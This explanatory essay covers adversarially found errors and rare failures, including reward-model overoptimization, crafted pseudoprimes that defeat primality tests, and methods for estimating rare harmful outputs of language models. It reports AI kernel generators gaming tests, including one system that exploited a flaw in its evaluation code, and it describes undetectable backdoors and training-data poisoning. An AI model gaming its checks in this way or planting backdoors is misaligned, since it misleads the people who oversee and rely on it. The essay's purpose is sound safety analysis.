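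In other fields too, errors can reappear elsewhere after a repair. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attacker trained against a neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. Retraining the network cut successful attacks at its weakest point by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339, but a new attacker then found a different weak point. No opponent chooses the noise in a quantum computer, however, so these errors matter only to the extent that natural noise produces them. Whether a search result counts against a system therefore depends on where its inputs come from.

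### Composite numbers built to pass as primes

Cryptographic programs test whether numbers with hundreds of digits are prime, and these numbers are far beyond the range in which a test with a few fixed bases is provably exact. The programs usually accept a small probability of error instead, but a test that is rarely wrong about random numbers can be wrong much more often about numbers chosen to fool it.

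The composite number 93 (3 × 31) passes the Miller–Rabin test for only 2 of the 92 possible bases, while 91 (7 × 13) passes for 18 of 90. Nearly all large random composites are like 93, and a randomly drawn base almost always shows that they are composite. But numbers like 91 are easy to construct by multiplying 2x + 1 and 4x + 1, where x is odd and both factors are prime. For example, x = 3 gives 7 × 13. As x grows, the share of bases for which the product passes approaches a quarter, the highest share possible for large composites.

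Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018), in *Prime and Prejudice*, attacked widely used cryptographic libraries with such numbers. OpenSSL's documentation gave an error rate below 2⁻⁸⁰, and by default the library tested 2,048-bit numbers with only two random bases. Two bases are enough for that error rate if the number is random, but a composite from the family above passes each round with probability about 1/4. It therefore passes both with probability about 1/16, more than 10²² times the documented rate. If the program silently rejects numbers that fail, the attacker can keep sending new ones until one passes.

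Other libraries had worse problems. GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, drew its bases from a random-number generator that always started in the same state, so the bases depended only on the number under test. The researchers built a 1,024-bit composite that always passed 15 rounds, the minimum recommended in the documentation. Several libraries, including Cryptlib and LibTomCrypt, took their bases from a fixed list of primes. The researchers built composites that pass for every prime on the list, so additional rounds don't help. Albrecht and colleagues later found that Apple's cryptographic libraries were also affected.

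These errors matter because two computers often agree on a secret key using numbers that one of them or a third party supplies. If a number that should be prime is composite in the right way, an eavesdropper can work out the key. The researchers built such numbers for the libraries Bouncy Castle and Botan. OpenSSL escaped this attack because it requires primes of a more restrictive form in that setting. In a real case that remains unexplained, the developers of socat, a tool for transferring data, discovered that a number built into their program for this purpose wasn't prime, and they couldn't rule out that somebody had planted it.

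Unpredictable bases solve the problem, because each round then has at most a 1/4 chance of accepting a composite, even one chosen by an attacker. With 64 independent rounds, the chance of an error is at most 2⁻¹²⁸ for any input. *A Performant Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing* (2020) presents a test with this guarantee, and OpenSSL's developers adopted it for version 3.0. On random odd 1,024-bit numbers, the test was 17% faster than the old default. It can be this fast despite its worst-case guarantee because most random numbers are composite and fail early, so the program rarely runs all the rounds.

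KataGo has no such remedy, because its errors depend on the position and nobody knows a random choice that would make every position safe.

### Training against an approximate reward model

Developers of language models often want answers that people would prefer, but they can't ask people to judge millions of them. So they train a *reward model* on a limited number of human comparisons to score answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The reward model is a fast but unsound replacement for human judgement, and the answers are its inputs.

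In this arrangement, selecting for high scores can find the errors without an opponent. Suppose the reward model ranks answers correctly except for one answer in a thousand, which is bad but scores higher than any good one. A system that picks an answer at random picks a bad one 0.1% of the time. If it generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it picks a bad one 9.5% of the time. With 1,000 answers, this rises to 63%, and with 10,000 to nearly 100%. The reward model is equally accurate in every case, but stronger selection for high scores also selects more strongly for errors that raise the score.

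Gao and colleagues measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model, the "gold standard", in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models on its judgements. They then optimised language models against a proxy and checked how the gold standard scored the results.

To measure how far training had moved a language model, they used the *KL divergence*, which is zero if the model's answers have the same probabilities as before and grows as it favours answers that it would rarely have given. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold-standard score for reinforcement learning follows the curve

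R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and the amount of data it was trained on. The score rises with d until log d = α/β − 1 and then falls, even if the proxy's score keeps rising. At log d = α/β, the score is back to its starting value. For example, if α = 3 and β = 1, the score peaks at a KL divergence of about 55 and returns to its starting value at about 403.

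A common safeguard is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this raised the proxy's score at a given divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold-standard score. Limiting the divergence also doesn't keep a particular bad answer out of the reachable set. A model that gives a certain kind of answer one time in a thousand can come to give it every time at a divergence of only log 1,000, or about 6.9.

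Developers can also skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold standard. The curve fitted the results about twice as well as a simple quadratic one. A correction meant to stop the models from favouring long answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. Removing the reward model is not enough, because the comparisons cover only some of the answers that training can reach.

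In practice, developers have no gold standard for checking when the score has peaked, so they would like to know in advance how much optimisation a given set of human comparisons can support. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), earlier research often took the reward model as given and didn't address this question, and Gao and colleagues found no clear law for the amount of data. The 2026 paper treats the divergence and the amount of preference data as separate budgets and derives theoretical limits for both. It describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal, so developers still need fresh human judgements during training to notice when the reward model's scores no longer reflect human preferences.

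### Fast code that passes the tests

A *GPU kernel* is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, for instance to multiply two matrices. Companies want fast kernels because they spend huge amounts of money running them for AI models. Language models can now write kernels, and a model typically earns a reward if its kernel passes some tests and runs faster than a reference program.

Here the search is over programs instead of inputs. A generator can make a kernel faster by leaving out work that the tests never require. This does not change the test results, so programs whose errors lie outside the tests earn a higher reward. Some of these errors may still occur on inputs that users supply.

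Suppose a kernel adds up rows of numbers in blocks of 256. If all the test rows have 4,096 numbers, the kernel can pass the tests without handling an incomplete last block. Given a row of 1,000 numbers, such a kernel adds up the first 768 and ignores the other 232.

Another shortcut skips a step in computing *softmax*, a function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities by dividing eˣ for each number x by the sum of all the eˣ. Carefully written programs first subtract the largest number from every x, which doesn't change the result but stops eˣ from becoming too large. A kernel that omits this step passes tests with small numbers, but for x = 100, eˣ is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, which is too large for the usual 32-bit format.

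A *data race* is harder to catch with tests. It occurs when two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time, at least one writes to it, and the result depends on which is faster. The kernel can then pass a test and later give a wrong answer on the same input. For such programs, the reachable set must include the possible timings as well as the data.

A generator can also exploit the test itself. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write kernels, had achieved speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Users soon found that some of the results were false. Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had found a memory-handling flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

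Less spectacular errors can stay hidden longer. *ProofWright* (2025) applied formal verification to kernels that a language model had written for KernelBench, a standard set of kernel-writing tasks, and found subtle errors that conventional tests had missed. It proved that 74% of the kernels in the easiest group use memory safely and have no data races, though the other 26% aren't necessarily wrong. Its proofs that a kernel computes the right result covered only some simple operations that treat each number separately.

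### Checking that two programs are equivalent

An *equivalence checker* tries to prove that a kernel gives the same result as a reference program on every input. One technique is to run both programs with symbols in place of numbers. If the reference returns (a + b) + (c + d) and the kernel returns (a + c) + (b + d), the checker can prove the formulas equal using algebra, without trying any values for a, b, c and d. If the proof covers all the sizes and timings that can arise, it rules out a shortcut that gives correct results only on the tested inputs.

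*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. Volta is sound, and it is also complete for a certain class of kernels. It can verify matrix multiplication and several versions of attention, the central operation in language models.

In *LARK* (Constantinides and Cheng, 2026), language models write the proofs too. An agent divides the kernel into segments, and the proof checker Lean confirms that the segments together amount to the whole kernel. Agents then prove each segment equivalent to the matching part of the reference program. People have to check only the Lean definitions of basic operations, which they can do before anyone generates a kernel.

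With two language models, LARK fully verified 10 of 12 simpler test kernels and all 5 more complicated ones. The developers also picked 10 kernels at random from popular open-source software for running language models. LARK verified nine and revealed a previously unknown data race in the tenth. These kernels had presumably passed many tests already, so one faulty kernel out of ten is notable, though the sample is small.

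LARK's proofs assume exact arithmetic. The careful softmax and the shortcut are equal for real numbers, so such a proof would accept the kernel that fails at x = 100. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) therefore reasons directly about the rounded numbers that the hardware uses. It also criticises ProofWright for having a language model translate the kernel into the language of the proof, because if the translation is wrong, the proof is about a different program.

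A generator rewarded for passing an equivalence checker will also search for errors in the checker. This is a strong reason to keep the trusted part small and to prevent the generator from altering the definitions or the reference program.

### Errors that exist but are too hard to find

Some errors may be so hard to find that no opponent or optimiser could reach them. The premise then changes from "no reachable input is in the error set" to "nobody can find a reachable input in the error set with a realistic amount of computation".

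The Baillie–PSW primality test, which Albrecht and colleagues recommend, relies on a premise of this type. It combines one Miller–Rabin round with a different kind of test. No composite below 2⁶⁴ passes both, so the test is exact for 64-bit inputs. An informal argument by the mathematician Carl Pomerance suggests that infinitely many larger composites pass, but nobody has found one. The test may therefore be unsound and still safe against every existing opponent. The evidence for its safety is that experts have tried and failed to construct a counterexample, which is weaker than a proof.

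Such a premise can hold for years and then fail. The hash function SHA-1 turns any file into a 160-bit fingerprint. There are more possible files than fingerprints, so some files must share one, but for years nobody could produce two that did. In 2017, researchers published a pair. Such pairs had always existed, but finding one took better methods and more computing power.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that whoever trains a classifier, such as a neural network, can deliberately plant errors in any model through a *backdoor*. This is a hidden change that lets someone with a secret key control the model's output by slightly altering the input. They also proved that someone who can only submit inputs and see the outputs can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

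This result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. Much of internet security depends on the same assumption. The result does not protect the backdoor from someone who can inspect the model's inner workings.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for some simpler learning methods that use randomly chosen features. Even a buyer who has the complete model and all its training data can't tell whether it contains a backdoor. For one of these methods, the proof assumes that *continuous learning with errors*, the problem of detecting a hidden regular pattern in noisy data, is hard. Cryptographers have linked its difficulty to that of well-studied lattice problems.

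The first result seems to support a safety argument. If no feasible search can find a planted error, random testing won't find one either, because drawing random inputs is itself a feasible search. Ordinary users and an optimiser that can only query the model will therefore almost never trigger the backdoor, so the planted errors are practically unreachable in all these cases.

But whoever holds the key can produce such an input at will. Suppose a bank buys a model that decides on loans. The supplier could sell applicants small changes to their applications that guarantee approval, and no test by the bank would reveal this. Someone who steals the key, or an employee who leaves with it, could do the same. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on who has the key, and the bank's main concern should be the supplier, who made it.

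The proofs also cover only the planted errors. The original model may have many ordinary errors, and nothing makes those hard to find. KataGo's weakness shows how easily a search can find errors that nobody designed to be hidden. Backdoors can also come from *poisoning*, where an attacker adds altered examples to the training data. The title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) says that these are of a different kind. If so, the hardness proofs are no reason to think outsiders can't find them.

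### Removing backdoors without finding them

In 2025, Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a user can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Their method uses known relations between the correct answers to different inputs.

For example, suppose the correct answer for x is the remainder when 7x is divided by 101, and a model gets this right for every x from 0 to 100 except 40. A user who needs the answer for 40 can draw a random number from the same range, say 25, and run the model on 40 + 25 = 65 and on 25 instead. The answers are 51 and 74. Subtracting gives −23, and adding 101 gives 78, the correct answer for 40. The user would run the model on 40 itself only after drawing 0 or 40, two of the 101 possible numbers. By repeating the procedure with several random numbers and taking the most common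 answer, the user can make an error very unlikely.

The attacker chooses the input, but the user's random number determines what the model receives. As in the repaired primality test, the probability of an error now depends on the user's random draws, which the attacker can't predict. The user doesn't need to know whether the model has errors or where they are.

This works only if the correct answers have a suitable structure. The 2025 proofs cover answers that are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other mathematically simple functions. Nobody knows of such a structure for deciding loans or interpreting photographs of runways, so users of models for those tasks can't yet protect themselves this way. They have to trust the supplier, train the model themselves, or design the system so that a wrong output does no harm.

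## Can very rare errors be treated as if they never arose?

A component whose errors are rare may be safe enough if nobody is searching for those errors. If it errs on one input in a billion, a program that uses it a thousand times will almost certainly never get a wrong answer, but a service that uses it a billion times a day can expect about one a day. The error rate is hard to measure, because very rare errors seldom show up in tests.

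### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a component passes n independent tests, which engineers drew from the same mix of inputs that it will meet in service. If it fails each test with probability p, its chance of passing them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the engineers can rule out any p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The limit lies where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

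Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, if a component passes n tests without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. After 3,000 such tests, the limit is one failure in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests don't show that. A single failure in the n tests would raise the limit to about 4.7/n.

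The rule also applies to hours of operation. Some safety-critical systems must fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing requires about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running at once would still need 34 years, and strictly speaking, a change to the software would require starting again.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods cannot establish such low failure rates. They also examined two ways to avoid the long test. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate, but they found that this still takes too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, in the hope that they fail independently. If they do, two versions that each fail once in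 100,000 runs will fail together once in 10 billion. But if just 1% of one version's failures also affect the other, they will fail together once in 10 million runs, a thousand times as often. Confirming that the overlap is small enough takes about as much testing as confirming the low failure rate directly.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion. Suppose an engineer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, treating all rates as equally plausible, and then sees the system run for t hours without a failure. The probability that it survives another s hours works out at

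t/(t + s)

If s equals t, this is one half. On this evidence alone, a system that has run for a year without failure has only an even chance of running another year without failure.

In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), the two authors explain that the billion-hour requirement had prompted their earlier paper. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the levels that engineers can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

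Safety standards have not settled how to treat such figures. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Adding evidence from before the test

The even chance in Littlewood and Strigini's example comes from starting with no opinion about the software. Engineers often know something about the software before they test it, for instance from a proof or the record of similar programs. Later work by Littlewood, Strigini and their colleagues expresses this knowledge as a probability that the software has no fault its inputs can trigger, which is the probability that the reachability premise is true.

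Suppose there is a 90% probability that the software has no faults, and it then runs for a year without failing. If it does have a fault, nobody knows how often the fault causes failures. Very frequent failures would have shown up already, and very infrequent ones probably won't occur next year either. The worst case is a failure rate in between, and it gives only about a 2.6% chance of a failure in the next year.

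For the next ten years, the worst case is about 7%, compared with 10% without the test. Most of the confidence in a long service life therefore comes from the original 90%, which somebody has to justify.

In 2012, Littlewood and John Rushby applied the idea to a pair of systems, one complicated and one simple enough that it may be perfect. The probability that both fail on the same demand is at most the probability that the complicated one fails times the probability that the simple one is imperfect. If these are one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, the probability that both fail is at most one in 10 million per demand. Engineers can multiply the two probabilities because whether the simple system is perfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Their doubts about the two numbers may still be connected, for example if both systems rely on the same mistaken requirement.

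### Collisions that random simulations miss

The ACAS Xu networks make it possible to compare a clean test record with known errors. Bak and Tran proved by backward search that the networks can let aircraft collide, and they also looked for collisions with random simulations. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters in level flight and another 100 batches in which the vertical gap between the aircraft was closing.

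In level flight, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, or one in about 88,000 encounters. With changing altitude, the average was 0.07, which means seven collisions in 150 million encounters. If collisions occur independently at that rate, a batch has none with probability

e⁻⁰·⁰⁷ ≈ 0.93

A team that ran one such batch would therefore see no collisions about 93% of the time, although the system can cause them. With only seven collisions to estimate from, the real figure could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 97%. By the rule of three, the team could claim at most one collision in 500,000 encounters. That would be true, since the measured rate is one in about 21 million. The team would be wrong only if it claimed that collisions cannot happen.

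An engineer could also wrongly conclude from the simulations that faster aircraft are safe. In all the simulated collisions in level flight, the system's own aircraft flew at 452.3 feet per second or less, but the backward search found a level collision at 881.6. With changing altitude, the highest speed in a collision was 343.0 feet per second in the simulations and 964.1 in the search.

These rates don't predict accidents in real traffic, because Bak and Tran sampled speeds and directions evenly across the whole operating range. Real aircraft fly at some speeds much more often than others.

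### The Pentium flaw and its typical user

The Pentium's division flaw shows how much an estimated error rate can depend on the assumed mix of inputs. In 1994, Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would get a wrong result once in 27,000 years, while IBM's estimate for the same processor was once in 24 days.

| | Intel | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Divisions per day | 1,000 | about 4.2 million |
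| Chance of an error per division | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Average time between errors | 27,000 years | 24 days |

Most of the gap comes from the number of divisions. IBM assumed a spreadsheet recalculates for about 15 minutes a day, at around 5,000 divisions per second. Few people used spreadsheets that heavily, and IBM had an interest in a rival processor, the PowerPC.

Intel's and IBM's estimates of the chance of an error per division differ by a factor of 90, because Intel assumed random numbers. The flaw affected only divisors with a particular run of ones in their binary digits. Numbers just below certain whole numbers have such a run, and rounding often produces them, as when a calculation gives 2.9999999 instead of 3. IBM argued that spreadsheets therefore contain dangerous divisors more often than random data would.

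Neither company had measured the divisions users performed. A business with 100,000 users could expect more than 4,000 errors a day by IBM's figures, but about one every 100 days by Intel's. Thomas Nicely, the mathematician who made the flaw public, was far from the typical user that either company assumed. He was adding up the reciprocals of *twin primes*, pairs of primes that differ by 2, which takes an enormous number of divisions.

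### When one error leads to others

Unlike a wrong quotient, a controller's error can make the next error more likely. In the lane-keeping example, the controller errs once the vehicle is more than 2 from the middle. A wrong correction there can push the vehicle further out, so the next correction may also be wrong, and the vehicle may never get back.

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated how much this can cost a program that learns by imitating an expert. Suppose that in the situations the expert gets into, the program makes a mistake with probability ε. A run has T steps, and each bad step costs 1. Assume the worst, that after its first mistake the program is in unfamiliar situations and gets every later step wrong:

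1. The chance that the first mistake happens at any particular step is at most ε.
2. A first mistake at step 1 costs T, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on down to 1 at the last step.
3. The expected cost is therefore at most ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

In the worst case, the expected number of bad steps grows with εT². If the program always recovered at once, it would be only about εT. With ε at one in a million and T at 1,000 steps, the expected number is 0.001 with immediate recovery and up to 0.5 without it. The chance of any mistake during the run is at most about 0.1% in both cases, but in the worst case a mistake leads to 500 bad steps on average.

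The calculation gives an upper limit, and many systems stay below it because they correct themselves. In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed letting the program act, asking the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and training it on the answers. If the program can then recover from any mistake before the mistake adds more than a fixed amount to the total, the total grows only in proportion to T. Testers can likewise measure the error rate in situations that the program itself produces.

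Feedback also undermines *conformal prediction*, a popular way to turn past errors into a bound on the next one. Suppose engineers measure a camera network's error on 99 images. If the next image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size. The chance that it exceeds the 95th smallest old error is therefore at most 5%. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors.

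The argument requires the old and new data to be *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, point out that data from systems with feedback are often not exchangeable. An aircraft that has drifted off the centreline takes its next picture from there, so large errors tend to follow one another. A controller that uses the new bound may also steer differently and reach positions that the 99 images don't cover.

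An adaptive version of the method widens the bound after each miss and narrows it otherwise. Nath and colleagues explain that this guarantees coverage only on average over a long run. A bound that fails on 1% of steps could have all its failures during a single landing.

Even with exchangeable data, the method does not make rare errors easier to test for. A bound that fails at most once in a billion cases needs 999,999,999 earlier errors to compare with.

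Nath and colleagues use a proof instead of statistics. A large network with millions of parameters proposes a path, and a small one with at most 100 neurons steers the vehicle along it. A verifier then proves that the vehicle stays safe while the small network follows that path, so the proof doesn't depend on what else the large network might have proposed.

### Estimating rare outputs of language models

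Researchers have developed methods for estimating a language model's error rate with far fewer tests than the rule of three requires. Many of these methods use *importance sampling*, which chooses tests so that the rare error occurs more often, then corrects the estimate for that choice.

Twenty tosses of a fair coin all come up heads in about one in a million trials, so an estimate from a few hundred trials will almost certainly be zero. With a biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time, all 20 tosses are heads in 12% of trials. The fair coin is (0.5/0.9)²⁰ times as likely to produce this result, a factor of about 7.8 millionths. Multiplying 12% by that factor gives the fair coin's rate of about one in a million.

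The method can fail if the event can happen in several ways. If the question is how often all 20 tosses match, the biased coin can produce 20 heads but will practically never produce 20 tails, so the estimate will be half the true value, and the error won't be visible in the results.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation in AI safety. They fed random text to small models with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often a particular *token*, a word or part of a word, would be the model's top choice for what comes next. They chose tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. (For the rarest tokens,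 even 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four hits, so the true values are rough.)

Two methods used importance sampling, choosing inputs that make the target token more likely. Another, *quadratic logit decomposition*, records the model's internal state just before the output instead of looking for such inputs. It splits each state into two parts, one of which lies along a direction that favours the target token. If the two parts are independent, every first part can be combined with every second part, so 65,536 recorded states yield 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method estimates the target's probability as the share of these that would produce it.

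All three methods did better than plain random sampling, and importance sampling did best. But the setting was much simpler than real use, because every input token was independent of the others and the behaviour was a single output token.

The comparison also had a weakness, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in a real application. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared the methods without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned zero. The decomposition tended to overestimate, because the two parts of the internal state are uncorrelated but not independent.

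Parulekar and Liu's method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones, much as six successive one-in-ten chances make one in a million. Their method was usually the most accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the decomposition method could do better than theirs because it tended to overestimate the probability. A developer deciding whether a potentially dangerous model is safe to release may prefer overestimates, and should not accept an estimate of zero from a search that found nothing.

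Some inputs are too hard to find, so ARC is interested in methods that don't search for them. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes the hash function SHA-256. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit output, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random.

ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a more ambitious plan to use a model's weights to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, without having seen an example of one, and then to train the model until the estimate is low enough. The author, who speaks only for himself, reports an algorithm that beats sampling on average for simple networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training adds structure that the estimate must account for. He writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of this,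 so the plan can't yet support a safety claim about a real model.

### Rare answers to the same request

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same request safely a thousand times and harmfully the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models that had been trained to refuse them. The table shows how many requests led to a harmful answer when the model always chose the most likely next token, and how many led to at least one in 10,000 random answers:

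| Model | One answer, most likely tokens | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those mistakes alone would affect about 63% of the requests. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge was generally more accurate than this, but even rare mistakes matter with so many answers.

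Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid generating 10,000 answers per request. They changed the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then corrected for the change. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also found that innocent rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A low estimate for one wording is therefore little evidence that the probability will be low for the next user, who will phrase the request differently.

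Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. They retrained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, but limited how far it moved from the original so that it wouldn't concentrate on one way of producing the event and miss the others. For events rarer than one in 10 million in their most easily checked tests, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. The estimates are still rough: with 128 samples each on the smaller model, 95% of them fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average. The two models were small by current standards, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates takes a lot of computation.

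In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of a modified one. They generate many partial answers and repeatedly shift computation to those that seem more likely to end in the rare event. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than with plain sampling, on both small models and large modern ones.

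### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Developers also need to know the risk from requests that nobody has sent yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to estimate how dangerous the worst request in a much larger deployment will be. For each test request, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities can reveal some risk even if the behaviour never occurs in the test.

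They then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of requests. Suppose it is 10⁻⁸ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has halved, and the method assumes that it will halve again with every tenfold increase. The forecast is then 10⁻² for 10,000 requests and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. (The factor of one half is only an example. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values, after taking logarithms twice.)

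They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, as were 72% of forecasts across all test sizes. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The method also forecast fairly well how often models with different instructions would choose power-seeking actions in multiple-choice questions, though models may act differently in practice.

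Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, because they needed to check the results. Forecasting from 1,000 test requests to a billion would span six orders of magnitude. The pattern might continue that far, but a rare kind of request absent from the test could break it.

They also assume that test and deployment requests come from the same source, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new applications as models improve. They suggest updating the forecast during deployment with users' actual requests. If the highest elicitation probability starts to rise, developers may then have time to restrict the model before the first failure.
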